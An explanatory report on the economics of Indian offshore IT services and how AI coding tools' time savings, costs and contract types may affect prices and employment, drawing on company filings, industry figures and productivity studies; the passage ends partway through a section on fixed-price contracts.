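# How AI coding productivity is likely to reshape offshore IT services employment

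## What do offshore IT firms sell, and why has revenue grown with headcount?

Offshore IT services are software development, testing, maintenance and technical support that firms sell to clients abroad and carry out mostly in lower-wage countries. The buyers are mainly large companies in North America and Europe, such as banks, insurers, hospital groups, retailers, carmakers and telephone companies. Such a company may depend on thousands of programs, some of them decades old, and it pays an outside firm to build new ones, maintain the old ones and provide support when something breaks. India is the main location, and its best-known suppliers are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro. They compete with Western companies such as Accenture, IBM, Capgemini and Cognizant, which also have large Indian workforces.

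Infosys' *Integrated Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes a range of client work. To help Hertz, the car-rental company, move off an ageing mainframe, Infosys staff analysed nearly three million lines of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and rebuilt the business logic in Java. Infosys also works on the support desk that Microsoft runs for customers whose systems cannot go down. ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, commissioned a system to classify and find documents in an archive of billions. Infosys' ten largest customers provided 20.5% of its revenue in the year to March 2026, so no single buyer dominates (Infosys, 2026).

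The Reserve Bank of India, which surveys software exporters every year, estimated their exports at $204.7 billion in the year to March 2025. The United States bought 52.9% of that and Europe 32.8%, with nearly half of Europe's share going to the United Kingdom. Staff working away from the client's premises delivered about nine-tenths of the total.

### How India became the main location

TCS, which the Tata group set up in 1968, and the firms that followed it began by sending Indian programmers to work at client offices abroad for months at a time. Moving the work to India required telephone and satellite links that the country largely lacked. Texas Instruments opened a design centre in Bangalore in 1985 with its own satellite connection, and from 1991 the Indian government offered exporters shared links and tax exemptions in designated software parks. The year 2000 problem then forced Western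 companies to check vast amounts of old code for two-digit years by a fixed deadline, and Indian firms had the people to do it. Many of those clients kept the Indian firms on to maintain their software.

India had enough engineers for this work because its engineering colleges taught in English and because several southern and western states let private colleges multiply from the 1980s. Graduates could read an American specification and discuss it with the person who wrote it. The time difference also helped, because a team in Chennai could fix problems overnight that a team in Chicago had reported in the afternoon.

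All this would have mattered much less without the gap in pay, which can be roughly measured from the accounts of Cognizant, a company based in New Jersey. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual filing with the US regulator, shows that 256,900 of its 351,600 employees, or 73%, worked in India at the end of 2025. Costs in rupees made up only about 23% of its operating costs, roughly $4.1 billion, or $16,000 a year for each employee in India, offices included. The other $13.6 billion covered 94,700 employees elsewhere, along with subcontractors, travel and resold products. Even if only half of that went on those employees, they cost about $72,000 each, more than four times as much.

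NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, credits a "low-cost, high-quality talent pool" for the industry's growth of 6–7% a year between 2015 and 2020. According to its 2026 study, *India's Technology Services*, growth reached 11–13% in the pandemic years and had dropped to about 3–5% at the largest Indian firms by the time of the study.

### What the work consists of

"IT services" covers several very different jobs, and workers in some spend much more of their day writing code than workers in others.

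| Line of work | What the staff do | Mainly writing or changing code? |
|---|---|---|
| Application development | Build new programs or add features to existing ones | Yes |
| Application maintenance | Trace faults, repair and update programs already in use | Largely, though much of the time goes on finding the fault |
| Testing | Design test cases, run them, re-run them after each change | Partly: automated tests are code, manual checks are not |
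| Infrastructure support | Keep servers, networks and user accounts running | No, apart from scripts |
| Engineering R&D | Design products for manufacturers, including the software inside them | Mixed |
| Business process management (BPM) | Customer support, payroll, accounting, claims | No |

A global capability centre (GCC) is an offshore office that the client owns and staffs itself. The table leaves out GCCs because they are a form of ownership and may do any of the six kinds of work it lists. A bank that opens a GCC in Hyderabad hires the same kind of engineer that Infosys would have hired, for much the same work, but pays no outside supplier. India had 2,117 GCCs with 2.36 million staff by May 2026, according to NewKerala's *India’s GCC Revenue to Hit $98.4 Billion by FY26, Driven by AI*.

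Nobody publishes a figure for the share of the industry that consists of coding. The trade association, Nasscom, groups development, maintenance, testing and infrastructure support as "IT services", which it values at $149 billion for FY26, the Indian financial year from April 2025 to March 2026. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) also lists $63 billion for engineering R&D, $59 billion for business process management (BPM), $23 billion for software products and $21 billion for hardware. BPM and hardware, a quarter of the total, are not coding work. Among services sold by effort, coding tools could directly affect at most IT services and engineering R&D, which together make up two-thirds of the total. The true share must be well below that, since both categories include many people who monitor servers, attend requirements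 meetings or design metal parts. An earlier NITI Aayog study put application development at almost a quarter of an organisation's technology spending.

Even these categories have unclear boundaries. The Reserve Bank counted $10.8 billion of engineering exports in its survey for the year to March 2025, while NITI Aayog puts exports of engineering R&D at nearly $56 billion. The most likely explanation is that exporters report software for cars, phones and machines to the Reserve Bank as IT services, while Nasscom classifies the same work as engineering.

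### How the client pays

Under a **time-and-materials contract**, the client pays for the hours or people supplied. For example, a bank might ask for twelve Java developers, agree a rate for each, and keep paying until it no longer wants them. If the job takes longer than planned, the bank pays for the extra time.

A **fixed-price contract** puts that risk on the supplier, because the client pays a set sum for a defined piece of work however many hours it takes. Infosys, for example, makes a provision in its accounts whenever it expects to lose money on an unfinished contract, estimating the loss from the effort or cost still needed to complete the work. It also sets money aside for support after delivery on its fixed-price contracts.

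Under a **managed services contract**, which runs for several years, the supplier takes over the client's systems and keeps them at an agreed service level, often promising price cuts in advance. Suppliers often price BPM work by volume instead, charging for each claim processed or invoice paid. Nasscom also reports a move towards outcome-based pricing, in which payment depends on a measured result such as savings achieved.

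Cognizant is unusual in publishing its revenue by contract type. Of its $21.1 billion of revenue in 2025, time-and-materials contracts brought in $9.1 billion (43%), fixed-price contracts $10.0 billion (47%) and transaction or volume-based contracts $1.9 billion (9%), according to edgar.tools' *Disaggregation of Revenues*, a table of figures from the company's filing. The table doesn't list managed services separately. Time and materials accounted for 51% of revenue from banks and insurers, but only 31% from healthcare and drug companies. On Cognizant's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), management linked its improved productivity to fixed-bid and transaction work passing half of revenue.

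Hours matter to more than 43% of Cognizant's business because fixed-price work is also priced from them. A supplier bidding for a fixed-price job estimates the hours, multiplies them by a rate and adds a margin for error. Its rivals make the same calculation with similar wages, so competition keeps the price closely tied to the hours. The contract type determines who gains or loses if the estimate is wrong, but it has much less effect on how the two sides arrive at the price.

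### From hours to margin

The arithmetic of the business fits in one line. Take an illustrative firm with 100 people in India, each with 1,800 available hours a year. The firm bills 85% of those hours to clients at $25 an hour:

100 × 1,800 × 0.85 × $25 = $3,825,000

The 85% is utilisation, the share of available staff time that the firm bills. The firm pays salaries whether or not it bills the hours, so its costs depend mostly on how many people it has and how senior they are. Suppose 60 of the 100 staff are juniors who cost $8,000 a year each, including office and benefits, 30 are mid-level at $20,000, and ten are senior at $45,000. Together they cost $1.53 million a year, or $15,300 a head, which is close to the Cognizant estimate above. The firm keeps $2.3 million, or 60% of revenue, before it pays for sales staff, head office and tax.

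That arrangement of many juniors under a few seniors is called the staffing pyramid. The table shows what happens to the same illustrative firm when one thing changes at a time.

| Illustrative case | Revenue | Staff cost | Surplus | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people offshore, 85% billed, 60/30/10 pyramid | $3.83m | $1.53m | $2.30m | 60% |
| Utilisation falls to 80% | $3.60m | $1.53m | $2.07m | 58% |
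| Pyramid becomes 40/40/20 | $3.83m | $2.02m | $1.81m | 47% |
| 20 of the 100 work at the client's site, at $80 an hour and $115,000 each | $5.51m | $3.52m | $1.98m | 36% |
| Firm grows to 120 people, nothing else changes | $4.59m | $1.84m | $2.75m | 60% |

Each point of utilisation is worth $45,000 a year to this firm and costs it almost nothing, which is why the companies report utilisation every quarter. According to Infosys' *Fact Sheet* (2026), Infosys billed 84.1% of available time in the last quarter of 2025 excluding trainees and 80.0% including them, down from 86.0% and 83.4% a year earlier. The gap between the two measures roughly reflects the cost of employing trainees.

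The pyramid affects the surplus more than utilisation does. In the third row, the client sees no difference because it pays a blended rate for the team, but the surplus drops by almost half a million dollars. A time-and-materials contract reduces the loss, since rate cards usually charge more for a senior engineer than for a beginner, but a fixed-price contract does not.

The fourth row shows the effect of the offshore share. Each person at the client's site brings in far more revenue but very little profit, so a supplier that moves an hour of work from Dallas to Pune reduces its revenue and improves its margin. Infosys had 76.9% of its effort offshore in that same quarter, up from 76.0% a year before, and Infosys (2026) told investors that its 3.1% revenue growth for FY26 came after a 0.7% reduction in the onsite mix. The table's 36% is close to the roughly 34% of revenue that Cognizant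 had left in 2025 after the direct cost of delivering its services, which was 66.3% of revenue. Selling, administration and depreciation brought its operating margin down to 16.1%.

The exchange rate also affects the margin, because clients pay mostly in dollars while staff earn rupees. Each 1% move in the rupee against the dollar shifts Cognizant's operating margin by about 0.17 percentage points, before hedging.

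### Why more revenue meant more people

Suppose the firm in the example wants 10% more revenue. Each person's available hours are fixed, so the firm can raise utilisation, raise its rate or hire. Raising utilisation from 85% to 93.5% would leave each person about three weeks a year for training and gaps between projects, and no firm runs like that for long. The firm could raise its rate from $25 to $27.50, but the client has quotes from competitors with the same wage bill in the same cities. Hiring ten more people would bring in the extra revenue at the same margin as the first hundred. For three decades that was the easy choice, because colleges kept producing graduates and clients kept asking for teams.

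Growth also sustained the pyramid. Juniors gain experience and expect promotion, and Cognizant alone has promoted about 110,000 employees since 2023. A firm that promotes people without hiring at the bottom moves from the first row of the table towards the third. To avoid this, it needs a steady intake of freshers, the Indian term for new graduates with no work experience, and it can bill them only if it has new work for them. Attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, helps by opening places. In the year to June 2026, 13.0% of Cognizant's technology staff left by choice (Cognizant, 2026). At that rate, a firm of 100 people must hire 13 a year to stay the same size and 23 to grow by a tenth.

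Cognizant's revenue rose 7.0% in 2025, and 2.6 points of that came from Belcan, an engineering company it had bought the year before. The remaining 4.4 points match the 4.4% growth in headcount, from 336,800 to 351,600. The match is partly a coincidence of dates, because the year-end count includes people who arrived late in the year. On a trailing twelve-month basis, the company reported that revenue per employee rose 5%. Revenue is therefore closely, but not exactly, tied to headcount.

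The industry has wanted to loosen the link between revenue and headcount for years, a goal it calls "non-linearity". In its annual discussion of results, published in India Infoline's *Management Discussions*, Wipro mentions investing in intellectual property that would break the link, alongside the usual methods of improving utilisation and prices. The idea is that a firm can sell software it owns a second time without needing a second team.

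AI coding tools also put pressure on this formula because they reduce the hours a task takes, and most of the contracts were priced on hours.

### The size of the industry, and revenue per worker

According to Nasscom's FY26 review, the whole Indian technology industry had revenue of $315 billion, up 6.1%, including $246 billion from exports. *Nasscom outlook* (Shrikanth G, 2026) reports that the workforce grew 2.3%, from 5.82 million to 5.95 million. Net headcount addition (hires minus all departures) was 135,000, compared with 133,000 the year before.

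Revenue therefore grew faster than the workforce. Revenue per worker rose 3.7%, from about $51,000 in FY25 to $52,900 in FY26 (1.061 ÷ 1.023 = 1.037). Some of this rise may reflect higher productivity. Business Standard's *IT services to cross $300 bn milestone in revenue for FY26* (2026) attributes the softer headcount growth to non-linearity. But several other things also affect revenue per worker.

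Exchange rates can change reported revenue even when the same people are doing the same work. Nasscom reports in dollars, but the Reserve Bank's survey found that exporters invoiced 9.6% of their sales in euros and 6.0% in pounds. When those currencies rise against the dollar, so does dollar revenue. Cognizant's revenue from continental Europe grew 8.2% in 2025 as reported, but 3.6% at constant exchange rates. A falling rupee lowers reported revenue because it reduces the dollar value of the $69 billion that the industry earns inside India.

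The mix of business matters at least as much. Business Standard names hardware and engineering R&D as the segments that led growth in FY26. A company that sells a server or resells a software licence books the full price as revenue and needs very few people to do it. GCCs, by contrast, bring in about $41,700 per worker on the May 2026 figures, well under the industry average, so every engineer who moves from a services firm to a GCC lowers the average slightly. The 3.7% also includes ordinary wage and price inflation, because it isn't adjusted for either.

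Nasscom also raised its FY25 revenue figure from $282.6 billion to $297 billion when it published the new review, according to Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*. Comparing the new $315 billion total with the old FY25 figure gives growth of 11.5% instead of 6.1%. The FY26 numbers were also estimates, which Nasscom released in February 2026, five weeks before the year ended.

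### Why the published workforce totals differ

Nasscom's count of 5.95 million workers covers IT services, BPM, software products, engineering R&D and hardware, for clients in India and abroad, and includes the GCCs. Nasscom restated GCC revenue and headcount in September 2024 after a detailed study, and Nasscom's *The Tech Industry in India likely to reach milestone $300Bn Revenue* (2025) updated the industry totals to match. It also found that Indian providers and multinationals, including GCCs, now each account for half of export revenue.

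The figure of 5.95 million workers is too high for offshore IT services alone. Subtracting the 2.36 million people in global capability centres (GCCs) leaves about 3.6 million, if both counts were made on the same basis. That remainder still includes call-centre staff, hardware workers and everyone who serves Indian customers.

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* gives a much larger figure for 2023, 7.5 to 8 million jobs. Its executive summary describes these as jobs in "the tech services sector", but a later passage defines them as jobs in tech services plus technology jobs in every other sector, so the figure includes programmers at Indian hospitals and steelmakers. The study counts customer service separately, at another 2 to 2.5 million people, whereas Nasscom includes much of it in BPM. Subtraction therefore can't convert one total into the other, and a forecast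 that starts from 8 million jobs is a poor guide to what will happen to Nasscom's 5.95 million.

The listed firms' own numbers are narrower and more international. Cognizant had 356,700 employees in June 2026, but more than a quarter of its staff work outside India, and its headcount excludes subcontractors. Firm-level figures are the most reliable of the three and the quickest to appear, but they miss anyone who changes employer within the trade. An engineer who leaves Infosys for an American bank's global capability centre (GCC) drops out of the listed firms' count but stays in Nasscom's. If the same engineer then joins the IT department of an Indian retailer, the job drops out of Nasscom's count but stays in NITI Aayog's.

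## How many hours do AI coding tools save on the work that is sent offshore?

AI coding tools have changed so much since 2022 that the time saved with one generation is a poor guide to the time saved with the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a developer types. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2022, was the first autocomplete tool to spread widely. An interactive agent writes and edits code while the developer watches and steers, and an autonomous agent works on a task alone. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that lets the model open files and run commands, and dates their mainstream use to the launch of Anthropic's Claude Code in February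 2025.

Most maintenance work starts with a ticket, a written request for a fix or change. An AI agent searches the codebase for the files relevant to the ticket, edits them and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to revise the edit and tries again. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change that developers normally review before adding it to the main program.

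Line completion mostly helped people who were writing new code, which offshore means application development and automated tests. It did little for a maintenance engineer who spends a morning finding the faulty line and two minutes changing it. Agents can also search for the fault and write tests, documentation and infrastructure support scripts. Separate voice and chat products now handle first-line support calls. People still agree on requirements with the client, approve changes to live systems and are responsible for the result.

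### The experiments up to 2025

The most repeated number in this field is that developers with Copilot finished a task 55% faster. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, that figure came from GitHub's own researchers, who timed 95 developers on a single exercise, building a small web server in JavaScript.

Trials inside companies gave smaller and much noisier results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which employers gave a random group of developers access to Copilot before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points. Microsoft's 1,746 participants worked mainly in the United States, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had another 3,054. Accenture's 320 participants in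 Southeast Asia were the closest to an offshore workforce, though that region does not normally include India.

The Accenture result is weak. Pull requests rose 17.9% with a standard error of 18.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 19% to a rise of 55%. Before the trial, each developer had submitted only about one pull request every seven or eight weeks, so there was very little to measure. Developers compiled their code 92% more often, while the share of successful attempts fell 17%, which would fit people accepting suggestions and then checking whether they worked. Accenture abandoned a second trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Microsoft carries nearly two-thirds of the weight in the pooled 26% estimate, so that figure mostly reflects the Microsoft result.

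METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later found a slowdown instead of a time saving. Between February and June 2025, it had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

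Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its update (METR, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning developers and 4% less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, partly because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruitment harder. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speedup of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

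These developers had a median of ten years' experience and knew their projects well. An offshore engineer who joined the client's account three months ago doesn't know the code well. That engineer may save more time with a tool that can explain it, but is also less likely to notice when the explanation is wrong.

### Agents in company codebases

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. It used engineers who adopted neither tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). This was in addition to any gain from the older Copilot features the engineers already had. The method showed no effect when tested on a fake rollout date in October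 2025, as it should.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company put no limit on usage. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Part of that rise was a general trend at the company, and the gain fell to 46% when the researchers compared each adopter with colleagues in the same month. Using two other statistical methods, they estimated the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, though they think both figures understate a gain that grows with use. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

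A percentage increase in output means a smaller percentage saving in hours. A team that does 24% more work in the same time spends 1/1.24 as long on each piece, a saving of 19%. By the same calculation, a 46% increase in output saves 32% of hours, and a doubling saves 50%.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, technical staff reported that agents saved them a median of nine hours a week. When staff described work they had done only because they had an agent, prototypes and experiments made up 23% of the answers and internal tools 20%. An offshore team whose client wants 40 tickets closed can do much less of this extra work, so its gain has to come from spending less time on each ticket.

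### From a task to a project

Suppose coding takes 35% of the hours on a project and a tool halves that time. The project then saves 0.35 × 0.5 = 17.5% of its hours. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need the other 65%.

The share of work that is coding therefore matters as much as the speed of the tool. Dubach (2026), a blogger who has reviewed the productivity research, puts this share at 25–35% of the software life cycle. He also cites monitoring data from the firm Software.com in which the median developer codes for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. The second figure is probably lower because it covers only active editing. If 11% were the right share, halving coding time would save 5.5% of working hours.

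Agents change this calculation because they also work on other parts of the project. The shares and savings below are illustrative.

| Part of the project | Share of hours | Points saved: tool halves coding time only | Points saved: agents on several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35% | 17.5 | 17.5 (half the time) |
| Testing | 20% | 0 | 10 (half) |
| First-line support after release | 10% | 0 | 4 (two-fifths) |
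| Documentation | 5% | 0 | 3 (three-fifths) |
| Code review | 5% | 0 | –5 (takes twice as long) |
| Requirements, design, release, management | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole project | 100% | 17.5 | 29.5 |

Testing makes the largest difference, so the saving on a testing-heavy contract could be well above the average. The support estimate is the least certain because it assumes that software resolves many calls without a person. The gain is smaller where AI only assists the person on the call. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer chat agents by 14%. A gain of that size would reduce support's four points in the table to about one.

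Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found that the gains from AI tools shrink between writing code and finishing software. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool made 180% more commits (small saved changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The researchers attribute this to people still having to review and release the code, and to AI output being a poor substitute for their effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. If hours stayed the same, 30% more releases would mean 23% fewer hours per release.

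Most of that software is public, and the study leaves out the internal company systems where offshore firms do most of their work. Those systems require more approvals before a finished change goes live, so more of the gain may well be lost before then.

### Old systems, regulated clients and review

Researchers disagree about whether offshore work is easy or hard for AI. *AI and Jobs*, a survey of 651 Indian IT firms by the Delhi economics institute ICRIER, describes the work as standardised and repeatable, which is where AI saves time fastest. But much of this work is on old systems, and He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, a gain they could not distinguish from zero.

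The "older" code at that company dates back to 2012 at most and is in a programming language that is still popular. A bank's core system may be decades older, with no surviving documents and no automated tests. An agent relies on tests to tell whether its change worked, so someone first has to write tests for such a system. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also cites a benchmark on which agents still struggled to configure and connect business systems with many parts.

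In COBOL migration, such as the work Infosys did for Hertz, AI can save a lot of time on one step but only a modest amount overall. An agent can read a COBOL program, describe what it does and draft a Java version far faster than a person can. The team must then show that the new program gives the same results as the old one, including for undocumented exceptions. For example, COBOL usually stores money as exact decimals, while a careless Java version may use approximate numbers and be a cent off on some accounts. Teams often run both systems side by side for weeks to catch such differences. Translating the code faster does little to shorten that period, and none of the experiments above timed such a migration.

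Tests don't catch every error. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who was supervising a coding agent and spotted an invalid calculation that had passed all its numerical tests. To catch such errors in insurance or payroll software, an offshore team would need someone who knows that field as well as the physicist knew physics.

Regulated clients add checks that the tools don't remove. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that almost no productivity research covers existing company systems under regulatory constraints. In *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development*, Bonin, Smolinski and Winiarski (2025) surveyed 68 IT workers in Poland and found that 58% named regulatory compliance as a barrier to using AI and 64% named inaccurate output.

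The client may also forbid the tools. Offshore engineers often work inside the client's network on code the client owns, and if the client won't let them send that code to an outside model, the tools save no hours on that account. A supplier that saves 17.5% of hours on accounts covering 60% of its work, and none on the rest, saves 10.5% overall. Staff may also choose not to use the tools. In the trials that Cui and colleagues studied, 30–40% of developers never tried Copilot even when it was free to them.

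Much of the saved time goes to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer handled twice as many. The company coped by automating more of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. A bank that requires a named person to approve every change can't cut human review this way, so its supplier would have to keep paying for those hours.

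So far the quality of the code seems not to have fallen. He et al. saw no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and from comparable human developers for 90 days after merging. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than the human code. Compared with human changes, developers reversed those by OpenAI's Codex half as often and those by Devin, another of the agents, 1.3 times as often. However, 90 days is a short period to study, because a client may keep a system for 20 years.

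### Model bills against Indian wages

Coding agents are billed by the token, a unit of text of roughly a word or less, and a long task uses many. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output per developer rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level over the same months, so the tool cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

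An expense of $856 is much larger relative to staff costs for an Indian employer than for an American one. The table shows how much more each person must produce before the tool lowers the cost of a piece of work, using the staff costs from the previous section: at least $72,000 a year for Cognizant's employees outside India, about $16,000 for those in India, and $8,000 for the illustrative junior.

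| Yearly cost of the employee | Extra output needed to cover $100 a month | Extra output needed to cover $856 a month |
|---|---|---|
| $72,000 | 2% | 14% |
| $16,000 | 8% | 64% |
| $8,000 | 15% | 128% |

The stricter estimate of the gain at that company was 46%. A gain that large easily covers the cost of the tool at the first wage but not at the other two. Heavy, unlimited use of the best models can therefore save many hours in Hyderabad without saving any money. Moderate use saves money almost everywhere, so offshore firms have a strong reason to ration the tools.

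Some firms have already begun to cap spending on AI tools. In October 2026, Business Today's *Accenture's $29 Claude cap raises a question for Indian IT* (2026) reported a cap on Claude spending at Accenture. *More for less* (2026), in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, reported that Uber had spent its 2026 AI budget on coding assistants in four months and then capped each employee's use. A cap may not reduce output much if it mainly limits the heaviest users. The consultancy Bain estimates that the top 5% of users in a company often consume more tokens than everyone else combined. It also reports that agents already cost more than offshore staff in a few kinds of work.

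Gartner (2026), a research firm, predicts that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Its analyst later said, in remarks reposted on Slashdot, that this assumes a worldwide average salary of $2,000 a month, and that "the goal is to alarm the industry". AI coding costs of $2,000 a month would exceed the full cost of Cognizant's average employee in India. Hindu Businessline's *India Inc. in flux* (2026) put the cost of AI coding at nearly three times an average Indian developer's salary in July 2026, which would imply far higher spending than even He and colleagues recorded.

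The comparison is more favourable to AI in first-line support, because simple calls don't need the best models. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) cites price guides in which an Indian call-centre agent costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a managed voice system costs 4 to 9. The paper describes the human as four to five times as expensive, but the midpoints of those ranges give a ratio of about two, and some of the guides come from companies that sell voice AI. It also cites a Gartner forecast that resolving a customer's problem with AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore agents cost.

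### Who reports each figure

Sellers of coding tools want the saving to look large. Apart from GitHub's 55%, a typical example is a University of Chicago study that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, publicised on its blog. Organisations merged 39% more pull requests after adopting Cursor's agent, according to Plushcap's summary of the post. Reporting a large saving helps offshore suppliers win bids but gives clients a reason to ask for lower prices. Firms that advise on AI costs benefit when the bills look alarming. Infosys (2026), for instance, warns in a paper on managing those costs that a software project's AI bill can reach several times the estimate by the sixth month.

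| Source | Reported result | Time saved per unit of work | Interest in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's exercise, in *Vibe Coding* | 55% faster | 55% | GitHub sells Copilot |
| Plushcap, on Cursor's agent | 39% more merged pull requests | 28% | Cursor sells the agent |
| Cui and colleagues, three firms | 26% more pull requests | 21% | Microsoft, which owns GitHub, employs two of the six authors |
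| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | 24% more merged pull requests | 19% | All three authors work for Microsoft |
| He and colleagues, whole company | 46% more pull requests | 32% | Company only supplied data; lead author has since joined Microsoft |
| He and colleagues, older code | 12% more, not significant | 11% | As above |
| Demirer and colleagues | 30% more releases | 23% | Used some internal Microsoft data |
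| METR, early 2025 | 19% slower | –19% | METR sells no coding tool |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | 4% less time, not significant | 4% | As above |

Workers' own estimates are higher than most of these. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff, who knew that earlier estimates had differed from measured results, gave the lowest answers of any group. Lines of code are an even worse measure. An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) could not work out the value of their organisation's increase in AI-written code, from four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month.

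The evidence fits a saving of about 10–25% of total hours on an offshore account where the client allows agents, with old systems near the bottom of that range and newer ones near the top. The 29.5% in the project table is possible, but only if agents also do much of the testing and support. The saving across a whole supplier will be lower, because some clients restrict the tools and some staff do work that the tools barely help with.

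These numbers are probably rising, because more capable models have come out since the two large company studies stopped collecting data in April 2026. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Dubach reports that this length reached 719 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and has doubled about every 128 days since 2023. However, METR's test tasks are tidier than a client's real ones.

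## How does a saving in hours become a lower price?

When AI cuts the hours a job takes, the type of contract determines who gains first. A client on a time-and-materials contract pays for fewer hours straight away. A client on a fixed-price or managed services contract keeps paying the agreed sum, so the supplier keeps the saving until the contract ends or the client renegotiates it. After that, competition leads suppliers to pass most of the saving on to the client.

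For example, a job might need 10,000 hours a year from a team in India. As in the illustrative firm of 100 people, the supplier charges $25 an hour, and its staff cost about $10 per billed hour. If AI cuts the work to 7,000 hours, the job needs four or five people instead of six or seven. That 30% saving is more than the 10–25% that the experiments support for most accounts, but it is close to what clients now ask for.

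| Illustrative case | Client pays | Staff cost | Supplier's surplus | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | 60% |
| Client pays for 7,000 hours, spare staff move to other paid work | $175,000 | $70,000 | $105,000 | 60% |
| Client pays for 7,000 hours, spare staff have nothing to do | $175,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 | 43% |
| Price stays the same, spare staff move to other paid work | $250,000 | $70,000 | $180,000 | 72% |
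| Price stays the same, client gets 3,000 hours of extra work | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | 60% |
| Client and supplier split the $75,000 equally, spare staff move | $212,500 | $70,000 | $142,500 | 67% |

If the supplier cuts its price in line with the 3,000 hours saved, the client saves $75,000 a year at the full hourly rate, while the supplier saves only $30,000 in wages. The supplier keeps its 60% margin but makes $45,000 less profit a year unless it sells those hours to another client.

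### Time-and-materials contracts

The client saves money immediately, but only if somebody reduces the hours. A bank that rents twelve developers pays the same next month whether or not they use an AI agent. If each ticket takes 30% less time, the team can close 43% more tickets, and the bank can either take the extra output or cut the team to eight or nine. The supplier has little reason to suggest the cut, since each lost hour reduces its revenue by $25 and its costs by at most $10. Even so, K Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, told analysts in July 2026 that his staff sometimes propose savings and that clients often respond with more work (TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026)).

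Clients seem to be making these cuts. Kotak Institutional Equities, an Indian broker, reported in August that AI was reducing the effort needed on time-and-materials contracts and that spending and volumes in software development had fallen (*AI Deflation, Weak Demand to Keep IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27*, 2026).

At renewal the supplier has little saving left to pass on, because the client has already stopped paying for the hours saved. The client can still ask for a lower rate or change the type of contract. Outlook Business' *AI Pushes IT Services to Outcome-Based Deals as Clients Demand Results* quotes Krithivasan saying in 2025 that some customers start on time and materials while a project is still taking shape, then move to a fixed price. A client that makes this move after AI has cut the hours locks in a price based on the reduced hours.

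If the supplier has no other work for the two people who leave the project, its surplus drops to $75,000. Kotak lists layoffs, delayed or smaller pay rises, and lower variable pay among the ways suppliers are protecting their profits.

### Fixed-price and managed services contracts

Under these contracts the supplier gains first. It still collects $250,000, and it makes an extra $30,000 a year if it can put the spare staff on other paid work. It therefore has a reason to take people off the job quickly, which it doesn't have under a time-and-materials contract.

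The AI bill comes out of that $30,000. If the remaining four or five people used AI as heavily as the developers whose AI bills reached $856 a month each, the total would be about $47,000 a year, more than the gain.

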